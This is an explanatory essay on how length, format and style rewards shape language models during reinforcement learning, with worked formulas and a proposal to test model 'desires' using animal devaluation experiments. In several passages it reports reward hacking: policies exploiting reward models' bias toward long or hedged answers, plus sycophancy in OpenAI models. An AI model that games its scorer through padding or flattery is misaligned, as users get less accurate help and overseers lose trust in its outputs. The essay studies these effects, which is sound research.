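# Length, format and style rewards and the dispositions they leave in language models

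## How length, format and style come to be rewarded

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word in a text is, and writes by drawing one word after another from those estimates. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them in stages. In the later stages, a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a fixed rule or a second model that has learned from people's choices between answers. Either kind can reward features that have little to do with whether an answer is right, such as its length, headings or tone.

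An assistant asked whether a tomato is a fruit could answer "Botanically, yes," but it might instead write a heading, a verdict in bold, five bullet points on botany and cooking, and a closing summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a similar contrast for a question about sleeping better. An early language model gives one sentence of advice, while a richer modern answer has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight and bullet points for every other day. A model that answers the tomato question at such length may be disposed toward long, formatted answers as an end in themselves, or toward approval, with length as a means, or it may have a habit that almost any question triggers. All three would produce the same answer about the tomato, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how such answers earn reward.

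### From web text to a chat assistant

Developers first pretrain a model to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Lambert gives a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with executive orders, an internet gambling deadline and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

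In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model to reproduce them, again one word at a time. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for most later recipes, and its examples covered about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A model can pick up headings and bullet points at this stage because the example answers contain them. This stage uses no reward, so the bullet points in a model's answers may not come from one.

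Next, developers collect preference data. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The contractors agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time. Many developers now use an AI model for some or all of these comparisons.

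The pairs serve to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training minimises −log P for the answer the labeler chose, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up relative to rejected ones.

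Last comes reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high scores more common. Left alone, the algorithm would drift toward whatever strange text happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. The quantity to maximise is then the average over prompts of

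r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and β a number that the developer picks. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

Several algorithms can do the maximising. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, compares each answer's score with the score predicted by a separate network, the critic. It makes answers more probable when they score above the prediction and less probable when they score below it, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Its loss also comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, as *InstructionCP* (2024) notes, but it replaces r(A) with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's. DPO therefore trains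 the policy directly on the preference pairs, including any regularities in them.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic instead. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes an answer more or less probable depending on whether its reward is above or below the average for its group. Developers often use it with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

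All of these methods give feedback on the answer as a whole. In the version of GRPO that Mistral describes in *Magistral* (2025), every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If the tomato answer wins because its botany is right, the heading above the botany is reinforced as much as the botany. Over many samples the effect on headings should average out, unless headings and good content tend to occur together.

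### Features that a scorer learned by accident

A preference pair records which answer a person chose but not why. The reward model lowers its loss by using any feature that helps predict the choice, whether or not it was the person's reason. Suppose longer answers win more often, perhaps because they contain more information or because hurried labelers take length as a sign of effort. The score will then tend to rise with length, and nothing in the loss limits this to questions where length helped. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because its search for high scores will lead to kinds of answers that were rare in the preference data, where the reward model's extrapolation is least reliable.

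*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the process as compression. People weigh many things when they compare answers, including truthfulness and tone, and a single number cannot keep them all separate. If an authoritative tone or tidy formatting regularly won approval, the score still rewards it. The policy can produce more of these features more easily than it can produce better content, so optimisation tends to increase them. Replacing human labelers with AI judges changes the source of the bias without removing it, because the score then reflects the judge's own biases about language.

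Ouyang and colleagues give an early example from their own model, InstructGPT. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin, the velocity and the distance. They remark that the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because their instructions had asked labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an instruction about humility led indirectly to long answers that OpenAI had not asked for.

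Length can also grow without a learned reward model. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, separate two causes. Under a learned reward model, the policy exploits the reward model's bias toward long answers. Under verifiable rewards, which reward only correctness (for example, by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem), reasoning grows longer because a longer chain slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. Length increases in both cases, so word counts alone can't distinguish the two causes.

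### Terms that a developer adds on purpose

The other route is open and deliberate. The developer writes a feature of the answer into the reward, alongside the reward for the task itself:

R_total = R_task + (weight × feature)

An auxiliary reward adds a weighted feature of the response to the main reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a method for making long answers more factual, uses the term for its format and length rewards. The feature can be a yes-or-no check, a word count or another model's output, and the weight can be negative or change with the circumstances.

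Mistral used rewards for format, length and style to train Magistral, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A response must begin with a tag that opens the reasoning, and must open and close the reasoning exactly once. Mathematical answers must also be in a marked box, and code in a marked block. A response that meets these format conditions earns 0.1, and a correct solution earns a further 0.9. A length penalty starts at zero and grows to at most 0.1 as the response approaches the maximum length. For one aspect of style, consistency of language, a response earns 0.1 when a classifier finds that the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. Mistral added this reward because earlier models had mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response.

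Format matters more in that scheme than its 0.1 reward suggests. A response that fails the format check gets 0 and no further grading, so a correct solution with a missing tag scores below a wrong solution with the tags in place. The format check comes first because the checking program has to find the final answer before it can verify it. The format reward serves the grader, and any benefit to a reader is incidental. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simpler scheme for an early version of its reasoning model, which adds an accuracy reward and a format reward for the reasoning tags at equal weight. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training on reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them.

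The weight of the length term varies a good deal between recipes. *MAGE* (2026), a method for training agents that play games and complete tasks, gives 10 points for success and −10 for failure. Its length penalty starts at half the permitted length and reaches at most 1 point, so an overlong success still scores far above a brief failure. Other recipes make the length term depend on success or on the other answers in the group. Li and colleagues list several, including the one used for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model. It gives a correct answer a bonus if it is close to the shortest in its group and a deduction if it is close to the longest.

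Nearly all of these terms favor shorter answers. Developers add them because training has already made answers longer than they want, so a finished model may show the effects of pressure both toward and against length.

A length penalty with a small weight can affect training as much as one with a large weight. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to an easy question, all correct, with lengths of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. If only correctness is rewarded, all four get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a penalty proportional to length is added, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight. The advantages are then about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the weight is large or tiny. This follows from a general formula that Li and colleagues derive, in which the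 length term enters the advantage even when the task reward is the same for every answer. Mistral normalises over larger batches, so the cancellation would not be exact there.

Li and colleagues propose multiplying the task reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term, so that an answer with no task reward gains nothing by being short. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which describes a method for open-ended tasks, still adds a reward for brevity, but only to answers that score above average on quality and are shorter than the average of those good answers. In a single update, length can then change how strongly training favours a good answer but cannot make it favour a poor one. The effect of an added term on the best available policy has to be calculated separately.

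Training recipes often reward some traits deliberately and others by accident. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* combines its length penalty with a score from an off-the-shelf reward model, which is there to keep the text readable. Whatever that reward model had learned about length or formatting therefore entered training alongside the penalty. OpenAI trained its models with rewards for a playful manner, to suit the "Nerdy" personality that users could choose for its assistant. In *Where the goblins came from*, from April 2026, the company traces a spread of goblins and gremlins through its models' metaphors to these rewards, with which it had unknowingly encouraged talk of such creatures. A year earlier, in a post on sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user), OpenAI had explained that it trains with reward signals from several sources, and that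 the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

### Where a preference could reside after training

An assistant that writes bullet points about tomatoes in ordinary use is not literally doing so to get reward, because no reward is given there. During training in the InstructGPT setup, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The policy never receives the score as input. The optimiser uses it to change the policy's parameters slightly, and only those changes carry over from one episode to the next.

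After training, the developer deploys the model with its parameters fixed. When someone asks about the tomato, usually no reward model runs, nothing computes a KL penalty, and a long answer gets no more reward than a short one. There are two partial exceptions: a company can have a reward model choose the best of several drafts before the user sees one, and it can collect users' ratings for the next round of training. Choosing among drafts doesn't change the parameters, and the ratings affect a later version of the model.

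So if the assistant has any preference for length or formatting, it must lie in how the trained weights respond to the text the model is given. That text also matters. Mistral trained Magistral with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every problem, that specified the required format, and found the training quite sensitive to the prompt's wording. A model trained this way might produce the format because the prompt includes an instruction to use it, because the problem resembles those it trained on, or because its weights make the format more likely whatever the prompt contains. The reward during training would have been the same in each case.

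## What an added reward term does to the best policy

Reinforcement learning moves a policy toward whatever earns the most total reward, so in theory a length bonus or format reward matters only if it changes which policy earns the most. Some added rewards never do, and the mathematics for identifying them predates language models.

### Added rewards that cancel out

Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) uses the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back again. With enough loops it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment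 in which this happened. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for steering toward its goal, without punishing it for steering away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

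F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the step leads from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a forward step gains 3 and a backward step loses 3, so riding in a circle gains nothing. More generally, the added term lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy don't change.

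Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change may alter it unless we know more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

A length bonus fails the condition. Suppose each token is a step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and every token earns 0.001. For this bonus to come from a potential that grows with length, the last step would have to subtract everything the earlier steps added, because every answer finishes in the same end state, which has only one potential. Real length bonuses subtract nothing, so a 300-token answer keeps 0.3 and a 100-token answer keeps 0.1.

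*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole answer as one step, which matches how a reward model scores it. With no intermediate states, potential-based shaping reduces to adding an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt x. A developer could give five extra points to every answer to a medical question without changing which answers training favours. Preference data don't determine b(x), because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A bonus for length, headings or reasoning tags differs between answers to the same prompt, so it can change which answers training favours.

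An added reward term that fails the condition can still leave the best answer unchanged. If a policy is free to settle on the top-scoring answer, the term changes its choice only when it outweighs the difference in task reward. MAGE's small length penalty, for example, only affects the choice between one success and another. But many everyday questions, including the one about the tomato, have several answers that are about equally good, and then even a tiny bonus determines which one scores highest.

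### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the best policy no longer puts everything on one answer. For a given prompt, the trainer maximises the average over answers of

R(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so this quantity must be equal for all answers. Solving for π gives the standard result that Lamparth and colleagues build on:

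π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total of those values over all answers, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, and the starting model gives the 100-token answer 70% of the time and the 300-token answer 30% of the time. The developer adds a bonus of 0.1 per 100 tokens, with β = 0.1. The short answer's weight becomes 0.7 × exp(1), about 1.90, and the long answer's becomes 0.3 × exp(3), about 6.03. The long answer's share is now 6.03 / 7.93, or about 76%. If the developer had instead added 0.2 to the reward for both answers, both weights would have grown by the same factor and the long answer's share would have stayed at 30%.

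The same bonus raises the probability of the long answer to only about 34% with β = 1, but to about 96% with β = 0.05.

The bonus also has an effect when the short answer is better. If the short answer deserves 0.2 more for quality, the best policy at β = 0.1 would give it about 95% of the time without a length bonus. With the bonus, the two advantages cancel exactly, and the policy stays at 70% short and 30% long. A length term can therefore lower quality a good deal without ever making a worse answer score higher than a better one.

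Multiplying the reward also changes the best policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way could therefore produce policies of quite different verbosity, because one spreads its scores more widely. Training code often divides rewards by their standard deviation, which in effect multiplies β by that deviation. GRPO normalises rewards in a similar way, but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies it converges to combine reward and starting model by a different rule. Under GRPO, the KL penalty also weighs less against the reward as a policy concentrates on a single answer. The percentages above are therefore exact for the KL objective but only a rough guide to a GRPO run.

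### Features that come along with length

The formula reweights whole answers, so rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany it in the starting model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues work out a case in which the features of those answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights c. The best policy then keeps the covariance Σ, and the feature means shift by Σc/β.

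If answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, a reward of 0.001 per token at β = 0.1 raises the average length by 100² × 0.001 / 0.1 = 100 tokens. If the number of headings has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with length, its covariance with length is 0.5 × 100 × 2 = 100. The average answer therefore also gains 100 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 1 heading, even though the added term rewards only length.

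It is hard to infer a model's rewards from its habits, because different rewards can produce the same habit. Extra headings might come from a format bonus, from a reward model that scores headings highly, or from a length bonus that added headings as a side effect. Penalties can have side effects too. In a training run by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened answers and also made them more confident and less accurate.

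### Format rewards run out and length bonuses do not

Many format rewards are all or nothing. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, trained models to solve jigsaw puzzles by listing the pieces in order. A response earned 1 for format if its reasoning and answer were each inside the right tags, every tag appeared exactly once, and the answer was a list of digits without repeats. Otherwise it earned 0.

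In the KL formula, an all-or-nothing format reward multiplies the weight of every compliant answer by the same factor, which is exp(1/β) for a reward of 1. A response with tidier reasoning or more tags earns no more, and one with a duplicated tag loses the reward. Once nearly all answers comply, the average reward can rise only slightly.

GRPO's advantages similarly fall to zero once every answer in a group complies. With eight answers to one prompt and format as the only reward, six compliant answers give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each compliant answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the other two about −1.73. If only one fails, its advantage is about −2.65, and the compliant answers get about +0.38 each. If all eight comply, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the format term contributes nothing to the update. At a compliance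 rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failure. The occasional failure still gets a large negative advantage, which can be enough to hold the format in place against the KL penalty's pull toward the starting model.

The advantages are also zero when none of the eight comply. A format reward cannot teach a format that the policy never produces, which is one reason to describe the format in the prompt, as Mistral did for Magistral.

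A length bonus without a cap keeps favoring longer answers as long as answers to the same prompt differ in length, which they nearly always do. Four equally correct answers of 600, 700, 800 and 900 tokens get exactly the same advantages as four of 200, 300, 400 and 500.

The KL formula doesn't guarantee a stopping point either, because it assumes that the reward has an upper limit, and a bonus per token has none. In the normal-distribution example above, the average rose by only 100 tokens because a normal distribution makes very long answers extremely rare. Suppose instead that the starting model has a 1 in 300 chance of stopping after each token, so its answers still average 300 tokens. Each further token makes an answer about 0.33% less probable, but the bonus raises its weight by about 1%. Longer answers therefore always gain weight, and the best policy writes until it nears the developer's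 token limit. How much an uncapped bonus can lengthen answers depends on how often the starting model writes very long ones.

Penalties on length keep pushing too, but with GRPO the push depends on how many answers are right. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is now the size of the penalty. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer contains the term

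−γ × (its length − pass rate × average length of the correct answers)

If two of eight answers are correct and both have 1,000 tokens, each is penalised for 750 tokens of excess length, although they are equally long. Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers in a group cause correct ones to be over-penalised. But when all the correct answers have the same length, dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect, because the group contains only two reward values and its normalised advantages are the same with or without the penalty.

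The normalised penalty has the most influence when every answer is correct, which happens mostly on easy questions. In Peng and colleagues' runs, a linear penalty cut one small model's output by about three quarters on grade-school problems and by about a sixth on hard competition problems. Easy problems may also have had more padding to cut.

### Several rewards in one number

Developers who combine rewards for correctness, format and length usually add them up and let GRPO normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information about how much better one answer is than another. In its example, there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so each answer totals 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (The figure is 0.71 and not 1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides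 by n − 1.) When the other answer satisfies neither reward, an answer that satisfies both therefore gets the same advantage as an answer that satisfies only one.

Adding rewards together can also erase the training signal. Suppose an answer earns 1 for correct content and 1 for correct format. If two of three answers have the right format but wrong content, and the third is correct but badly formatted, all three total 1 and all the advantages are zero.

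*Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, and *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) both point out that when rewards differ in scale, the one that varies most within a group dominates the total. The weight a developer assigns to a term is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

Liu and colleagues propose a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 2 then produce advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1. For the three answers that total 1 each, the format advantages are the exact opposites of the correctness advantages, so with equal weights they still sum to zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, which is true of each reward taken alone.

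Normalising each reward separately can make a small length bonus count as much as correctness. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 300, and the reward is 1 point for correctness plus 0.1 per 100 tokens. Without normalising, the correct answer totals 1.1 and the wrong one 0.3. If the trainer normalises each reward first and weights them equally, the correct answer gets +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for length, and the wrong answer gets the reverse. Both total zero, so training doesn't favour the correct answer. The developer can avoid this by giving the length bonus a small weight after normalising.

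Even then, changing the weight may have less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to competition problems ran over the limit. Overruns clearly increased only at 0.25. They attribute this to stopping early being much easier to learn than solving harder problems. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, changing the weight had a steadier effect.

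### From the best policy to a trained network

A training run may not reach the best policy. In Liu and colleagues' runs with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers met the 4,000-token limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps, but correctness dropped at first. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to decline again and the longest answers grew sharply, although the length reward stayed nearly full. Total reward was falling, so the run was moving away from the best policy. Results also depend on training time, which the formula for the best policy does not include. Zhang and colleagues' smaller model solved none of the jigsaw puzzles at the start and 66% after 27,360 training steps.

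The formula also treats each prompt separately and makes no prediction for prompts that never appeared in training. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change how it answers questions about cooking. Whether a format reward given only on mathematics will put headings into those answers depends on how the network generalises, which the reward function does not determine.

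The formula gives only the probability of each answer, so a network that matched it perfectly could still write long answers from habit, from a preference for approval or from a preference for length.

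## What would count as wanting length for its own sake

To tell whether a model pursues length or writes at length out of habit, we need an account of wanting and situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of desire. Psychologists who study animal learning use an experiment called the devaluation test to distinguish actions done for their outcome from habits.

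### Theories of desire

The most widely held theory ties desire to action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest form, a creature desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This would mean that any verbose model wants length, but also that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. Philosophers therefore commonly prefer a refined version, on which a creature desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, but someone with a stutter doesn't look for different ways to stutter.

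On the refined version, a model that wants length should find other ways to produce it when the usual one is unavailable, and its behaviour should depend on its information about which ways work. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but an experimenter can at least give a model different information and see how its behaviour changes.

The refined version still counts too much as desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who starts to serve that way because of this belief. He does what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Similarly, a system prompt that describes the assistant as prone to rambling might make a language model ramble simply because rambling is a likely continuation of that description.

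Other theories tie desire to pleasure or to seeing something as good. The pleasure theory is of little use here because researchers have no agreed way to check a language model for pleasure. The goodness theory is easier to apply, since a model that rates longer answers as better when judging has at least something like a favourable view of length.

Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Applied literally to language models, this theory oddly implies that if anything wants length, it is the training setup as a whole. The reward model or word-counting rule represents length and, together with the optimiser, turns that representation into learning, while the policy is the part that changes. After deployment, a representation of length has no learning left to drive.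 Critics already find it hard to accept that, on this theory, a creature unable to move or feel could have desires. A deployed assistant is roughly the reverse case, since it acts but doesn't learn.

A desire is intrinsic if its object matters at least partly for itself, and instrumental if the object matters only as a means. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) also discusses realizer desires, whose objects are instances of something else the person wants. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want to avoid shouting at a noisy drunk because holding back is an instance of tolerance, not a means to it. Similarly, a model could write long answers because it aims at thoroughness and treats length as part of being thorough.

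### Four readings of a long answer

Length would be an *intrinsic end* for a model that pursued it for its own sake. The best support for this reading is Schroeder's account of how new intrinsic desires form. A small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. In time the child wants her presence for its own sake, whether or not it noticed the connection. A model might come to want length in a similar way. Under a length-biased reward model, topics and correct answers change from prompt to prompt, but longer answers keep scoring higher. If the network represents the length of its answer, strengthening the link between that representation and the choice to continue would raise reward on every prompt.

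The analogy is loose, because the child's learning starts from desires it already has, and it isn't clear that a score satisfies any desire of the model. The argument also has a gap, since during training a model could get length only by writing a longer answer. A model that would also have pursued length in other ways earned nothing extra, so the reward did not favour a general pursuit of length over a habit of writing long answers.

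On the *instrumental preference* reading, the model writes at length because it expects length to bring something else, most obviously approval. Instrumental desires are the easiest kind to explain, since they come from reasoning, conscious or not, that one thing would make another more likely. A language model could learn that length may bring approval before reinforcement learning begins, because web text contains plenty about examiners who mistake length for effort. Many training recipes also reward length in some places and penalise it in others. Across such a mixture, a policy that works out what each scorer rewards would get more reward than one that always writes long answers.

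Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce models that pursue reward. *Two notions of a goal* recounts Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target, because a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, and that computation may have been about tomatoes, not reward. The writer known as gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* sets out this exchange and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when each of them is right.

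Part of the disagreement may be about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a state that an agent aims at from a measure of success that its learning process uses. Once training ends, the agent keeps acting but stops learning, so it can still have a goal in the first sense but not the second. Length could therefore have been a measure of success throughout training without becoming something the deployed model aims at.

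The type of system matters as well. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. In Butlin's view, only those that use a model of their environment to search ahead act for reasons. A language model that reasons in writing about what a grader will accept is closer to this than one that answers immediately, though written reasoning need not involve search.

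A *context-bound habit* requires much less of the model. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, define a habitual action as one that a cue triggers because the cue was present when the action was rewarded, whatever the outcome is now worth. This fits how training works. An update makes an answer more probable after a given prompt, and it can do so without the model representing the score, the scorer or even its own word count. Magistral's system prompt, for example, could have become such a cue.

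Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws a distinction that bears on how much more than habit to expect from reward training. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, so it yields systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs over an episode. Supervised learning systems, Butlin writes, only learn to produce better outputs to individual inputs. The preference training used for InstructGPT looks more like supervised learning if the whole answer counts as one output, because the episode ends with the score. If each token counts as an output, the answer is an episode with many steps. A heading changes the text that the model goes on to continue, which makes bullet points more likely and may raise the final score. This training could teach a model to set up the rest of its answer, but it gives the model no practice at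 getting anything beyond the answer.

A *general habit* works the same way, but with a much broader cue. If developers reward length on many thousands of varied prompts, the only thing those prompts share may be that a user's message has ended and the assistant's reply is due. Every conversation with the deployed assistant contains that cue. The change inside the network could also be very simple. Suppose a model has a 1 in 5 chance of stopping after each sentence, so its answers average five sentences. Training that lowers the chance to 1 in 10 would double the average to ten on any topic, and this could happen without the model pursuing any goal.

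One model may fit several readings. A father can want his child's welfare for its own sake and also because worry would keep him awake. Likewise, an assistant could add closing summaries out of general habit but use bullet points only where it expects a reader to like them.

### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and fed them another regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test at the lever with no food delivered, the first group pressed less than the control group.

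The aversion came from pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The control rats also had an aversion, which later tests showed was about as strong, so illness alone could not explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn at the lever that pressing now brought something unpleasant. A rat pressing purely from habit would have carried on, but these rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

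Continued pressing isn't always a sign of habit, however. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews earlier experiments in which pairing sucrose with illness once reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test, and others in which it reduced pressing without the second taste. In the paper's own study, thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After the illness, the rats cut back on the action closest to the reward, but they cut back on the earlier one only after tasting the sucrose again. An experimenter should therefore check that a language model has registered an outcome's new value before calling its unchanged behaviour a habit, perhaps by asking it what the outcome is now worth.

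Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. One common view equates habit with model-free learning, in which an agent stores a value for each action. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that these values need extensive relearning when a route is blocked or a state changes value, whereas an agent with a model of its environment can update the part that changed and work out the consequences. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes more recent accounts, which tie habits to strength built up through repetition. In language model training, reinforcement learning is a rough counterpart of model-free learning, and supervised fine-tuning is a rough counterpart of learning by repetition. A habit that comes from supervised fine-tuning alone has no reward for an experimenter to devalue.

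### Running the test on a language model

In a discussion of compulsive behaviour in people, Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for agents built on language models. Two identical copies of an agent earn rewards for their responses to certain cues, one over a short training period and the other over a long one. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The final test gives no feedback, so the agent can't learn from it.

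Comparing a briefly trained copy of a model with an extensively trained one shows whether long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. The analogy with people is uncertain. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through overtraining.

The silent version is awkward to run with the usual training methods for language models. If every answer in the devaluation phase earns zero, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the policy learns nothing about the reward. A KL penalty would still pull the policy toward its starting model and shorten its answers, whatever had made them long. Under PPO, the critic would still predict the old scores, so a score of zero would give a negative advantage and make the answers just written less likely. This is more like teaching a rat that its lever no longer delivers food than like making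 the food unappealing.

A proper test needs an outcome that the model can observe. Suppose an agent sees its points after each answer and can exchange them for extra attempts at a task. In a separate phase that involves no long answers, it finds that points can no longer be exchanged for anything. The experimenter then asks the original questions again, with points hidden, and compares the agent's answer lengths with those of an identical copy for which an unrelated token lost its value instead. This copy corresponds to the control rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

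If the model stops writing long answers when points become worthless, it was probably writing them for the points. If it continues, it may have a habit, or it may value length itself. Devaluing the reward cannot separate these two explanations, because a rat that had come to enjoy pressing levers would keep pressing after the pellets made it ill, just as a rat pressing out of habit would.

### Five tests

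Separating the four readings takes a combination of tests. The simplest, *scope*, checks whether long answers appear in situations unlike those where training rewarded them. *Devaluation* makes the reward worthless but keeps the original cues.

*Substitution* blocks the model's usual way of producing length but leaves another available. For example, the experimenter limits answers to 50 words but lets the model save notes to a file. A model that pursues length should use the file for the words it had to leave out, while a model that pursues approval should look for some other way to please, which may be short. The experimenter compares how much the model writes in the file with and without the limit, because an empty file may itself trigger a habit of writing at length.

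Before concluding anything from an empty file, the experimenter must know that the model can use the file. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that repeated failure may reflect limited ability and not a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build ability into their measure:

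goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the agent's abilities − random performance)

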